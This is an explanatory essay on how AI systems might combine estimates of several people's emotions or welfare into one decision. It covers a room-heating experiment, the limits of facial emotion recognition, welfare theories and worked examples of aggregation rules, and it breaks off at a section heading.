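# Combining estimates of people's emotions or welfare in AI decisions

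## From individual estimates to a group decision

An AI system sometimes makes one choice for several people, such as the temperature of a shared office, a family's holiday plan, or the style of answer for everyone who uses a chatbot. One way to do this is to estimate each person's emotions or welfare, combine the estimates into a single number or ranking, and act on the result. Engineers have built experimental systems that heat rooms this way. According to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), researchers often expect emotion recognition (using a machine to infer a person's emotion from their face, voice, body, physiology or text) to be useful in work meetings, classrooms and team tasks.

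The question of how to combine what is good for different people is much older than AI. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow published his main results in 1951. *Social Welfare Functions*, a section of the recent textbook the AI Safety Book, suggests that functions from this field could help beneficial AI systems make decisions.

### One temperature for four people

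*Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which software chose the temperature of a room in a Seoul laboratory. Two men and two women in their twenties shared the room for three days in January 2025. The researchers told each participant whether to sit or stand and whether to wear light or heavy clothes, so a temperature that suited one person often left another cold. The room had one heating unit, with settings from 22°C to 26°C.

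The software reached its decision in five steps: it recorded signals, estimated each person's state, put the estimates on one scale, applied an aggregation rule, and acted. Other systems that make group decisions from estimates of individual members follow much the same steps, though they may combine two of them.

The Seoul setup recorded the room with two webcams that took two frames a second, twelve thermometers along the edges of the room, and sensors for humidity, air speed and radiant heat. Other designs use signals from the body. In *Towards Achieving Thermal Comfort through Physiologically Cloud based controlled HVAC System*, Ihianle, Machado and colleagues (2022) propose wristbands that measure heart rate and the electrical response of the skin, though they had not yet built the system. People can also supply the signal deliberately. In *Humans-in-the-Building*, Wang, Tang and Schenato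 (2024) simulate a room where each occupant presses a button for cold, comfortable or hot.

Neural networks found each person in the images, inferred from posture how much heat the body was producing, and inferred from the garments how well the clothes held it in. A separate program used the twelve thermometers to work out the air temperature where each person was. These values went into the Predicted Mean Vote, a standard engineering formula that predicts how warm a person will feel, from −3 for cold through 0 for neutral to +3 for hot. In one scenario, two people with the same clothes and posture scored 0.68 points apart because one was in a cooler part of the room. Each person's score is an individual estimate, meaning the number or label that a system assigns to one person.

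Some systems estimate a person's preference at this point instead of their sensation. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) describes a separate model for each participant that uses heart rate and skin temperature to estimate the probability that the person wants the room cooler, unchanged or warmer. Preference and sensation can differ because some people like to feel slightly warm.

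The third step, putting everyone on one scale, is easy to overlook in the Seoul system because the formula does it automatically. The system applies the same equation to everyone, which assumes that a −1 represents the same degree of cold for each person. Ihianle and colleagues object that the formula ignores individual differences in physiology and psychology, and two people with identical clothes and posture may well differ in how much the cold bothers them. Using a separate model for each person avoids that objection but creates another problem. If one model gives an 80% probability that its wearer wants more heat, that figure measures the model's confidence and may be a poor guide to how badly the person wants it.

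Then comes the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual estimates into a group signal: the single number, label or ranking that the system acts on. Kim and colleagues tried three rules:

- The median of the four scores.
- A weighted average, $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$, where $s_i$ is a person's score. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for scores between −1 and +1 and $s_i^2$ for anything further out, so people in marked discomfort count for more.
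- The median plus the average distance of the four scores from it. The researchers added this correction because people often still feel comfortable slightly below neutral in the heating season.

The choice among the three rules can determine whether a room is judged too cold or too warm. In one scenario, after ten minutes at 23°C, the four participants' scores (averaged over three runs) were −1.13, 0.05, −0.07 and −1.88. The median of these scores is −0.60 (rather cool), the weighted average is −1.19 (distinctly cold), and the third rule gives +0.15 (slightly too warm).

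Finally, the system picked the temperature setting that would bring the group signal closest to zero. It chose 26°C every time under the weighted average, 25°C or 26°C under the median, and anywhere from 22°C to 26°C under the third rule.

These differences made some people more comfortable and others less. Under the weighted average in the scenario above, the formula's score for the coldest participant, who was sitting in light clothes, rose from −1.7 to −0.9. Another participant's score rose from 0.18 to 0.6, just outside the band from −0.5 to +0.5 that engineers treat as comfortable for about 90% of people. The participants' reports, which they gave every two minutes on the same seven-point scale, showed more discomfort than the formula estimated. The room reached 26.8°C, and most of the others said they were warm. Only 57.5% of reports fell within one point of neutral, compared with 85%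 under the median and 100% under the third rule.

Which rule did best overall depends on whether success means exact neutrality or coming within one point of it. Averaged over the four scenarios, the median produced the most reports of exact neutrality (59.8%, against 56.1% for the weighted average and 52.8% for the third rule). The third rule kept the most reports within one point of neutral (98.3%, against 91.1% for the median and 86.5% for the weighted average). Kim and colleagues judge the third rule the most effective on average, which follows from the wider band, but it ranks last on exact neutrality.

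These percentages are weak evidence for how to heat a building. The study had four participants and ran each rule once per scenario, and some of the afternoon runs started warmer because the building had stored heat. In another scenario, Kim and colleagues credit the weighted average with a much larger improvement for the coldest person than the median, but the final scores were nearly the same (−1.49 and −1.55), and the improvement was larger mostly because the weighted average's run started colder. The arithmetic with the three formulas is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these experimental conditions.

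A group signal can also be on target when nobody is comfortable. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the buttons send +1 for cold, 0 for comfortable and −1 for hot, and the controller keeps the sum at zero. The four users' ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 19.5 and 20°C. If they tolerate no deviation from these, then at 19°C two press hot and two press cold, so the signal is zero even though all four are uncomfortable. Wang and colleagues call this outcome fair because equal numbers are too hot and too cold, but they do not argue for this notion of fairness over other notions.

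If each user tolerates three degrees either way, nobody presses a button between 17 and 20°C, so there appears to be no conflict. The controller then picks whichever temperature in that range uses the least energy, which can cause discomfort that the buttons are too coarse to register. On the model's finer measure of discomfort, which runs from 0 to 1, the worst-affected user can reach nearly 0.69, compared with 0.26 when the tolerance is one and a half degrees.

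### Affect, emotion, preference and welfare

Whether someone feels cold is a narrow target. Systems that estimate something broader may have any of four targets, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Affect is how good or bad, and how calm or aroused, a person feels at a given time. *Affect as a Psychological Primitive* (Barrett and Bliss-Moreau, 2009) treats these two dimensions as features of a single state, so a person cannot feel pleasant or unpleasant without also being aroused to some degree. Emotions are named states such as anger or joy, and in the tradition that Barrett and Bliss-Moreau follow, affect is one ingredient of an emotion. Psychologists have not agreed on how to use these terms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a popular textbook that uses "emotion" and "affect" interchangeably.

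A preference ranks one option above another for a particular person. Economists and engineers often infer preferences from choices, but choices also reflect habit and fatigue. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter from a textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry whose owner eats crisps whenever they are in front of him but would rather eat something healthier.

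Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person, either overall or at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three standard families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that a life is made better by goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that are not merely pleasure or satisfied desire.

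Hedonism and desire theories can judge Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine differently. Someone plugged into the machine has every sensation of writing a great novel but writes nothing. A simple hedonist has to count that life as going very well. A desire theorist can reply that the person wanted to write the novel, and that this desire remains unfulfilled. According to the encyclopedia, desire theories are popular today partly because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they thought choices could reveal. Emotion-reading machines raise the same practical difficulty.

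The four targets can differ at the same moment. A runner in the last miles of a marathon may feel dreadful, want very much to go on, and be having one of the better days of her life.

### Ranking options for a group

The Seoul controller computed a number for the room's current state and then acted to bring that number to zero. A more general approach is to predict how everyone would fare under each available option, then rank the options with a social welfare function, which takes everyone's welfare and returns a ranking of outcomes for the group.

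The term has two uses, which differ in their inputs. In Arrow's sense, which Stanford's chapter follows, the input is each person's ranking of the options. The economist Amartya Sen developed a framework with a richer input. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* describes it as assigning an ordering to each profile of numerical utility functions, with one function per person. A ranking can show that someone prefers 24°C to 22°C, but not whether the difference is trivial or makes them ill. Sen argued that a planner who ranks outcomes for a whole society may need welfare measurements that can be compared between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning.

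Almost everyone accepts the Pareto condition: if everyone is better off under X than under Y, X must rank higher. In a stronger version, X ranks higher if at least one person is better off under X and nobody is worse off. An example shows how much the condition leaves undecided. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev must all live with the same option out of three, and the numbers give each person's welfare from 0 to 10.

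| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a fourth option gave everyone 4, the Pareto condition would rank it below C, where all four people do better. The stronger version would also rank it below B, where Dev still has 4 and the others have more. Neither version ranks A, B and C against one another, because moving from any one to another makes someone worse off. Moving from A to B gives Dev three points but takes two each from Ana, Ben and Chloe. Moving from B to C gives Dev one more point but takes three from Ana and two each from Ben and Chloe. Reasonable rules select different options.

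The numbers in the table are correct by stipulation and comparable between people, which is more than any existing sensor can offer. The choice still depends on whether three points for Dev are worth six points spread over the other three people, and no further fact about how any of the four feels will settle that. So combining estimates is a different problem from reading one person correctly. Work on emotion recognition addresses the second problem, with mixed success. Better readings are worth having, since a wrong number for Dev could change which option a rule selects, but a system with perfect readings would still need an aggregation rule. *Modeling Group Dynamics for Personalized Robot-Mediated Interactions* (2023), a paper on robots that interact with groups, notes in passing that when a system estimates each person's affect first and then combines the results, the way it combines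 them is an important factor.

If one temperature suits everyone, or if each person can have a separate heater, nobody has to compromise. When people who want different temperatures must share one setting, somebody has to decide who gives way, and engineers make that decision whether or not they describe it as one. Ihianle and colleagues would have occupants who are less sensitive to temperature compromise more. That is a defensible way to distribute discomfort, but while wristband data can identify those occupants, it can't show that they should put up with more. Asking the occupants to pick the rule may help, but if they choose different rules, those choices need to be combined too.

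## What an emotion reading says about a person's welfare

The table for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev stipulated how well each of them would fare. To estimate Dev's number from his face, a system must infer what he feels from his expression, and then infer from that feeling how well his life is going for him. Either inference can fail on its own. The system may misclassify his polite smile as pleasure. It may also correctly detect his misery at his father's funeral but equate misery with low welfare, and so wrongly conclude that he would be better off not minding his father's death.

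### From expression to feeling

Many people believe that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic face, such as a scowl for anger or a pout for sadness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) checked this belief against more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett and colleagues examined how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and how rarely they make it when they don't feel it (specificity).

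A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants examined how reliably people's faces show the expected expression when they feel an emotion. In a typical study, researchers show people something that should evoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record their faces. People made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31.

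Specificity is largely unknown because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion, and the examples that do exist are discouraging. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the smile that psychologists long took for a sign of real happiness, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

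The probability that a scowling person is angry depends on the missing figure, which is how often she scowls when she isn't angry. Suppose someone is angry for 10% of a meeting and scowls 22% of the time when she is angry. If she also scowls 5% of the time when she isn't angry, perhaps because she is concentrating, there is about a 33% chance that she is angry when she scowls. If she scowls only 1% of the time when she isn't angry, the chance is about 71%. The absence of a scowl is weak evidence that she isn't angry. In the 5% case, it lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to about 8%.

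Signals from the body don't solve this problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily measure or combination of measures reliably distinguishes one emotion from the others. When people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

All this evidence concerns named emotions, but estimating welfare may require knowing only how pleasant a person's feelings are. Pleasantness seems easier to read from a face. In several small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, people shown photographs of faces could often tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones, though they did not reliably pick the emotion that Western researchers expected. But reading pleasantness still depends on context. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her expression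 is easy to misread in the close-up, but the full photograph makes her triumph clear.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their co-workers think that looking for six fixed expressions was the wrong test, and they use machine learning to look for statistical patterns in many more. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 types of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions don't vary arbitrarily between places. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the study linked expressions to contexts, and people at a wedding may smile for a photograph whatever they feel.

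A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people what they felt. It collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, along with the viewers' own reports of their emotions. Human raters and a neural network described each face, and a regression used those descriptions to predict how people felt about the video. Predictions from one person's recording correlated with the reported emotions at only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Predictions from the average face of everyone who watched the same video correlated at 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers.

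These predictions were of the average viewer's report, so the figures of 0.26 and 0.14 measure how well one person's face predicts what people in general felt, not what that person felt. People's faces varied so much that a single American recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average expression, and a single Japanese one 3.1%. The conditions also favoured face reading, because participants were told to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, work at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-recognition technology.

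The two groups' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. Faces carry information about feelings, and it shows clearly when researchers average over many people watching the same thing. A controller with four people in a room has only one face for each person. It could average many readings of each person over time to remove some of the noise, but that would not correct for someone who habitually smiles when she is uncomfortable.

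### What the training labels record

Greene's 2020 report for the Partnership on AI, *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, lists several things that a system may be designed to recognise: an outward expression such as a smile, the emotion someone conveys, the emotion an observer would perceive, or the emotion the person feels. Developers usually want to recognise what the person feels, but their training data mostly record what observers perceive, because it is cheap to show strangers clips and ask what emotion they see.

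One of the neural networks in the 2024 study, a typical case, was trained on 247,292 YouTube clips of faces. English speakers in India gave these clips 342,546 ratings, about 1.4 per clip. The raters ticked every label that seemed to fit the face. If the network learned this task perfectly, it would predict the raters' answers, including their mistakes.

Even a label from the person who makes the face may not show what that person feels. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries copy expressions from photographs and rate the emotions in them. Those ratings record what people take a face to mean, and someone can copy a grieving face without grieving. Speech researchers have compared speakers' own ratings with listeners' since at least 2008, and *What You Feel Is Not What They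 See* (2026) treats predicting self-reported emotion from observers' labels as a separate problem.

Self-reports have faults too. People have to put a feeling into words, which those with alexithymia find difficult or impossible. Barrett and colleagues point out that every available criterion for an emotion involves human judgement at some point, so "accuracy" always means agreement with someone's judgement. Interpreting a test result therefore requires knowing whose judgement the system agreed with.

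*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with people on two versions of a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Each question shows the area around someone's eyes and offers four words for the person's state of mind. GPT-4o took each version 100 times. The human scores came from existing results for 17,680 people on the original and 9,295 on a newer version with more racially diverse faces. GPT-4o averaged 90% on the original, against 71% for people, and 83% on the newer version, against 62%.

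Groups of people were more accurate than groups of GPT-4o runs. The researchers drew groups of 5 to 90 and took each group's most common answer. Estimated accuracy was 99.8% for groups of people and 95.9% for groups of runs on the original test, and 96.0% and 92.4% on the newer one. A likely reason is that different people make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, while runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake.

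But the test itself favours crowds. When Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the current version in 2001, they kept a question only if at least half of a sample of adults chose the intended answer. The answer key is therefore close to a record of what most people say, and a large group will nearly always match it. The photographs came from magazines, and the key is not based on what the people in them said they felt. GPT-4o's 90% shows that it predicts the usual interpretation of a pair of eyes better than most individuals do, but not how often that interpretation is right.

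The four options also make the task easier. Barrett and colleagues report that people agree much more about faces when they choose from a short list, and that with other options they often call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Tests without a fixed list give lower scores. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tested 19 models that could name emotions freely, and reports 54.8% from text alone, 55.6% from video and 47.2% from audio. The materials and scoring differ from the eyes test, so the gap between 90% and 55% only roughly indicates how much the list helps.

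A model can score well overall but badly on the emotions that matter most. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) found that general-purpose models used without further training did worse than specialised ones. It lists results for Emotion-LLaMA, a model trained for emotion tasks, on DFEW, a collection of film clips. In the better of two results, the model scored 77.1% overall and 93.1% on happiness, but 44.2% on fear and 3.5% on disgust. The collection has many happy clips and few disgusted ones, so the model could miss nearly all the disgust without lowering its overall score much.

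Another weakness of speech tests is that a model can do well on some of them by reading the transcript. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (October 2026) notes that collections of recordings differ in how plainly the words alone reveal the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. A model that relies on the words would fail with someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, a case that is especially important for a system that looks after people's welfare.

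### Who has the last word on what someone feels

If models keep improving, they might one day identify people's emotions more accurately than the people themselves can. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that the person would still have the final authority, because measurement cannot settle everything about an emotion.

Inoshita defines the meaning of a text or picture as the distribution $\theta = (\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K)$, where $\theta_c$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives it label $c$. If half of all annotators would label it "confused" and half "disappointed", adding annotators won't produce agreement, and a model that predicts "confused" with high confidence leaves out half of the meaning.

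A small sample also makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Disagreement can be measured as $1 - \sum_c \theta_c^2$, the chance that two random annotators choose different labels, which is 0.5 here. The same formula applied to the answers of $n$ annotators gives, on average, $(1 - 1/n)$ times the true value, or 0.4 for five annotators. With more than twenty possible labels, five answers are also far too few to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably.

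Inoshita then adds an explicit moral premise that if a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as authoritative about that quantity. Inoshita gives the final authority to the person who has the emotion.

The mathematics supports only a weaker claim. Under Inoshita's definition, the observed shares converge on $\theta$ as the number of annotators grows. Fifty annotators would yield 0.49 on average, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ removes the bias even with five, though an estimate from five votes is still very noisy. The main obstacle to learning the distribution is therefore the cost of annotators. A model can report a real split, even though the split cannot be reduced to one correct label.

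The distribution describes what annotators would say about a person's emotion, and their disagreement doesn't show that the person knows better. Inoshita gives separate reasons for trusting the person: people have the best access to their own history, goals and circumstances, and a wrong label from outside can distort how they understand themselves. These are good reasons, and they would apply even if every annotator agreed. They give people authority over how their emotions are interpreted but don't make them infallible, and Inoshita doesn't claim that they do.

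### People whom the systems misread more often

Average accuracy also conceals differences between groups of people, the best documented of which are cultural. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on viewers in one country and applied it to viewers in another, its predictions got worse. Expressions of joy and disgust, among others, were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe. The predictions improved greatly once the researchers rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country. Without that step, a model trained on American faces would tend to underestimate how strongly a Japanese viewer feels.

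Rescaling cannot help if an expression means something different in another culture. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. Observers also recognise expressions from their own cultural group better than those from others, as *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* notes, so it matters where the annotators come from. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during emotional events.

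The best-known evidence of racial bias is now dated. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally, and Microsoft's system rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature. GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on the racially diverse version of the eyes test, but this doesn't necessarily show the same bias, because the two versions also differ in vocabulary and picture quality, and the human average fell by 9 points.

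Accuracy also varies with the age of the person photographed. Kim, Bryant and colleagues reported in 2021 that four commercial systems all recognised emotions most accurately in young adults and least accurately in older adults, with little or no difference between men and women. They tested the systems in 2019 and 2020, so their result is a reason to check current systems, but the age gap may have changed or disappeared since then.

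Some disabilities affect how a person's face shows emotion. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, so a camera may record little expression in someone with strong feelings. Even among healthy people, facial muscles vary in size and arrangement, and some people lack certain muscles. Autistic people may pose or produce expressions differently. In a 2016 experiment by Brewer and colleagues, both autistic and non-autistic observers found the posed expressions of autistic people harder to recognise than those of non-autistic people. Since autistic observers did no better, hiring them as annotators would probably not be enough to fix the labels. A model that learns how one person expresses emotion from their own reports of how they feel might do better, if they are able and willing to give those reports.

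### From feeling to welfare

Suppose that a system could read Dev's affect perfectly. To get from there to his welfare, it would need an argument like this:

1. Someone's welfare consists entirely in pleasant and unpleasant experience, which is the hedonist's claim.
2. The pleasantness of affect captures everything that is pleasant or unpleasant about an experience.
3. The welfare of a stretch of life is the sum of the pleasantness of its moments.
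4. The system's readings cover enough of those moments.

The first three premises imply that Dev's welfare over a period of length $T$ is $W = \int_0^T v(t)\,dt$, where $v(t)$ is how pleasant his experience is at time $t$, with negative values for unpleasant experience. Arousal is not a separate term in this formula, so excited joy and calm contentment count equally if they are equally pleasant.

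The fourth premise is already a problem. A reading taken while Dev is in the dentist's chair gives $v$ at one bad moment, but the treatment may spare him months of toothache. A hedonist who cares about his welfare would want him to stay. So even if hedonism is true, a system that acts on a momentary reading makes mistakes unless it can also predict what he will feel later.

The second premise is open to question. A warm bath, a good joke and news of a friend's recovery are all pleasant, but it is hard to identify a sensation they share. The philosopher Fred Feldman responds that pleasure is better understood as an attitude of enjoying something or being glad about it. On this view, a runner can enjoy a race while her legs hurt, and a sensor that mostly detects the pain will underestimate her welfare.

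Most critics attack the first premise, usually with Nozick's experience machine, which can simulate any experience a person wants. A perfect affect reader would give the same score to a real novelist and to someone in the machine with a simulated experience of writing a novel. Anyone who thinks the real novelist's life is going better therefore has to reject hedonism, or at least its simple form.

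Hedonists can reasonably reply that people may refuse the machine because they dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave it for reality. Close to half of those who read a neutral version of the story chose to stay. If contact with reality were as important as the usual reaction to Nozick's example suggests, far more of them should have wanted to leave. The result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, since about half still wanted to leave.

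Feldman considers a different reply, that a pleasure counts for more when the person takes it in something true. This gives the real novelist the better life and keeps welfare tied to enjoyment. But a sensor could not then measure welfare, because the system would have to know whether the novel exists. If someone is delighted because she believes her colleagues admire her, a camera can at best detect her delight, not whether they admire her.

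A more practical problem is that people adapt to deprivation. Amartya Sen argued that people who live in poverty or oppression for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small things and to want little, so their feelings and desires can understate how badly off they are. An affect reader might rate a well-paid employee with a delayed flight as more miserable than a labourer who has never had enough to eat, and if it sent help to whoever felt worst, it would then help the employee.

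A hedonist can answer that the labourer's welfare depends on more than the present reading. Hunger and illness usually cause suffering that a camera misses or that comes later, and he would probably feel much better if his conditions improved. So hedonism can recommend helping him, as long as someone compares how he feels now with how he could feel. This answers much of Sen's objection, but not the case of someone who has adapted so completely that improved conditions would not make her feel any better. The hedonist has to say that the improvement would not benefit her, which many people find hard to accept. Desire theorists face a similar difficulty if she has also stopped wanting anything more.

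Grief is a bad feeling that people may want to keep. A widow might refuse a pill that removed her sadness overnight, and say that not grieving would be worse. A hedonist can explain this by saying that she cares about things besides her own welfare. She may grieve out of loyalty to her husband, just as people give up comfort for their children, and her sadness can be bad for her even though she is right to accept it. Grief may also preserve memories that will comfort her later. The first explanation is coherent, and it lets the hedonist keep the view that each hour of sadness lowers her welfare. Even then, if the widow has good reason to refuse the pill, a low emotion reading is a poor reason for a system to cheer her up without asking.

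Life satisfaction, people's own judgement of how their lives are going, can also differ from how they feel during the day. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, while their day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2023 Kahneman revised the second finding with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers. They found that mood levels off only for the unhappiest minority and keeps rising with income for most people. The size of the gap is therefore in doubt, but life satisfaction and mood are still different things. A new parent, for example, may be exhausted all week and still rate her life very highly.

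Some evidence supports hedonists here. People judge their whole lives in a few seconds, using memory, which is selective. In studies of painful medical procedures, Kahneman and his colleagues found that patients remembered mainly the worst moment and the end, and largely ignored how long the pain had lasted. If pain is bad while it lasts, an accurate minute-by-minute record could be a better guide than the patient's own summary. The record would still leave out achievements and relationships that she values for reasons other than how they feel, and that omission matters unless hedonists are right that these add nothing to her welfare in themselves.

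Severe and lasting distress is bad for someone on nearly any theory of welfare, because people rarely want to suffer and objective-list theories usually count pleasure or freedom from pain as good. A reliable reading of such distress would therefore be strong evidence of low welfare. A mildly pleasant reading is much weaker evidence that someone is doing well, since a labourer who has adapted to deprivation or a person in an experience machine would produce it too.

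### Predicting feelings from the situation

A system can also predict how people will feel from what is happening to them, without reading their faces. *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika et al., 2022) introduced two datasets for this purpose, with more than 60,000 videos in total. In the first, annotators recorded which emotions each video evoked, giving a distribution of responses for each. In the second, they judged which of two videos was more pleasant, and a model can learn from many such comparisons to place videos on a single scale of pleasantness. Mazeika and colleagues found that models built to recognise actions and objects could learn both tasks, with room for improvement.

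This approach has a clear advantage over face reading because annotators label their own reactions instead of guessing someone else's. It also lets a system compare options before they affect anyone. But the paper treats the scale of pleasantness as a scale of wellbeing, which assumes the hedonist's first premise. And when a video shows an accident, the labels describe how the viewer feels rather than how the victim feels.

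In data from Cowen and colleagues, English-language and Japanese reports of which videos evoked amusement, fear or sadness had correlations above 0.9, after correction for differences within each group. The correlation was lower for how pleasant the videos were (0.74) and near zero for how arousing they were (−0.07), though only 118 people rated pleasantness and arousal, compared with 1,220 for the named emotions. The lower agreement on pleasantness is still a difficulty for an AI built on a hedonist view of welfare, because pleasantness is what it needs to estimate.

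*MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) tests 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, on emotions in images. It scores how well a model identifies the dominant emotion and how closely its answer matches the full distribution of emotions. The second score is more useful for decisions about a group. If a film delights 70% of viewers and frightens 30%, a prediction of "delight" leaves out the frightened viewers. Even the full distribution doesn't show who they are, and a system picking a film for four friends needs to know which of them, if any, it would frighten.

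The Seoul heating system had the same limitation. Engineers designed its comfort formula to predict the average vote of a large group, so it could not identify an occupant who always feels the cold.

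## Comparing one person's estimate with another's

Suppose a system gives both Ana and Dev a 4 out of 10. If each is scored on their own scale, their feelings may differ a lot. Ana's scale may have an offset, so that she gets a 4 in a mood that would give Dev a 2. Her scale may also be more stretched, so that the same disappointment lowers her score by three points and his by one. People's questionnaire answers differ in both ways. Machine readings also differ because some people smile out of politeness and others show every feeling on their faces.

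Doubts of this kind led economists to stop comparing people's feelings for several decades. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists became interested in reported happiness again only in the 1970s. Robbins's doubt is hard to maintain in everyday life. A nurse who treats a crushed hand before a splinter is comparing two people's pain, and few would call her comparison a guess. But a rule that adds up welfare often needs much finer comparisons than hers.

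### Four grades of comparison

Social choice theorists classify welfare numbers by which conversions leave their meaning unchanged, just as converting 20°C to 68°F leaves the temperature unchanged. The more such conversions there are, the less information the numbers carry. In the table below, $u_i$ is person $i$'s number, and the multipliers $a$ and $a_i$ are positive. The examples use options A, B and C for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev.

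| What the numbers support | Harmless conversions | Example of a meaningful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any increasing function, a different one for each person | Dev fares better under C than under B. |
| Gains and losses within a person | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | Dev gains three times as much from moving from A to B as from moving from B to C. |
| Comparable gains and losses | $a u_i + b_i$ | Moving from A to B helps Dev more than it hurts Ana. |
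| Comparable levels | $a u_i + b$ | Under A, Dev is worse off than Ana. |

Each row also supports the kinds of claim in the rows above it. The table doesn't cover one common case, in which a planner knows who is worse off than whom but not by how much. Applying any increasing function to the estimates then leaves that ranking unchanged, as long as the same function is used for everyone.

Engineers can use the table to check an aggregation rule by applying a harmless conversion and seeing whether the rule still picks the same option. If it doesn't, its choice depended on something that the numbers don't measure. For example, suppose the planner knows only who is worse off than whom, and replaces every number in the example with its logarithm. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, still picks C. The sum switches from A to B, so in this case it picked A only because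 of the arbitrary units.

### An offset and a stretch for Dev

With the true numbers, A totals 29, B 26 and C 20, so A is the choice under the sum rule. Under maximin, the choice is C, where nobody has less than 5.

Now suppose that Dev smiles politely whatever happens, and the system reads him as 5 points better off than he is under every option.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev (read 5 too high) | Sum | Lowest |
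|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 34 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 31 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The sum still favors A by three points because the error adds 5 to every total. Maximin switches from C to B. Dev is actually the worst off under both A and B, but the system estimates that he is the best off under B, so maximin protects Ben and Chloe instead.

A stretch, by contrast, can move the group's choice towards one person's favourite option. Suppose Dev's face exaggerates his feelings, so the system multiplies his true values by $k$. The totals become $28 + k$ for A, $22 + 4k$ for B and $15 + 5k$ for C. A has the highest total when $k$ is below 2, B when $k$ is between 2 and 7, and C, Dev's favourite, when $k$ is above 7.

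Under maximin, the effect of stretching Dev's values depends on the point they are stretched from. If the system multiplies them from zero, a large $k$ makes him look well off, so maximin moves to options that suit him less. It picks C for $k$ up to 1.25, B for $k$ between 1.25 and 7, and A for $k$ above 7. But an expressive person more plausibly exaggerates in both directions from a neutral state. If neutral is 5, so that Dev's reading is $5 + k(u - 5)$, maximin picks C for every $k$, while the sum still switches options at $k = 2$ and $k = 7$.

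Engineers could find Dev's offset by taking a reading when he feels neutral. Subtracting it from his other readings would help maximin a good deal. It would not help with the sum, which depends on how far his readings move when his feelings change by a given amount. To measure that, the system would need a second known point on his scale, such as a mild discomfort that it has reason to think is equally bad for everyone.

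### Normalising by range and by variance

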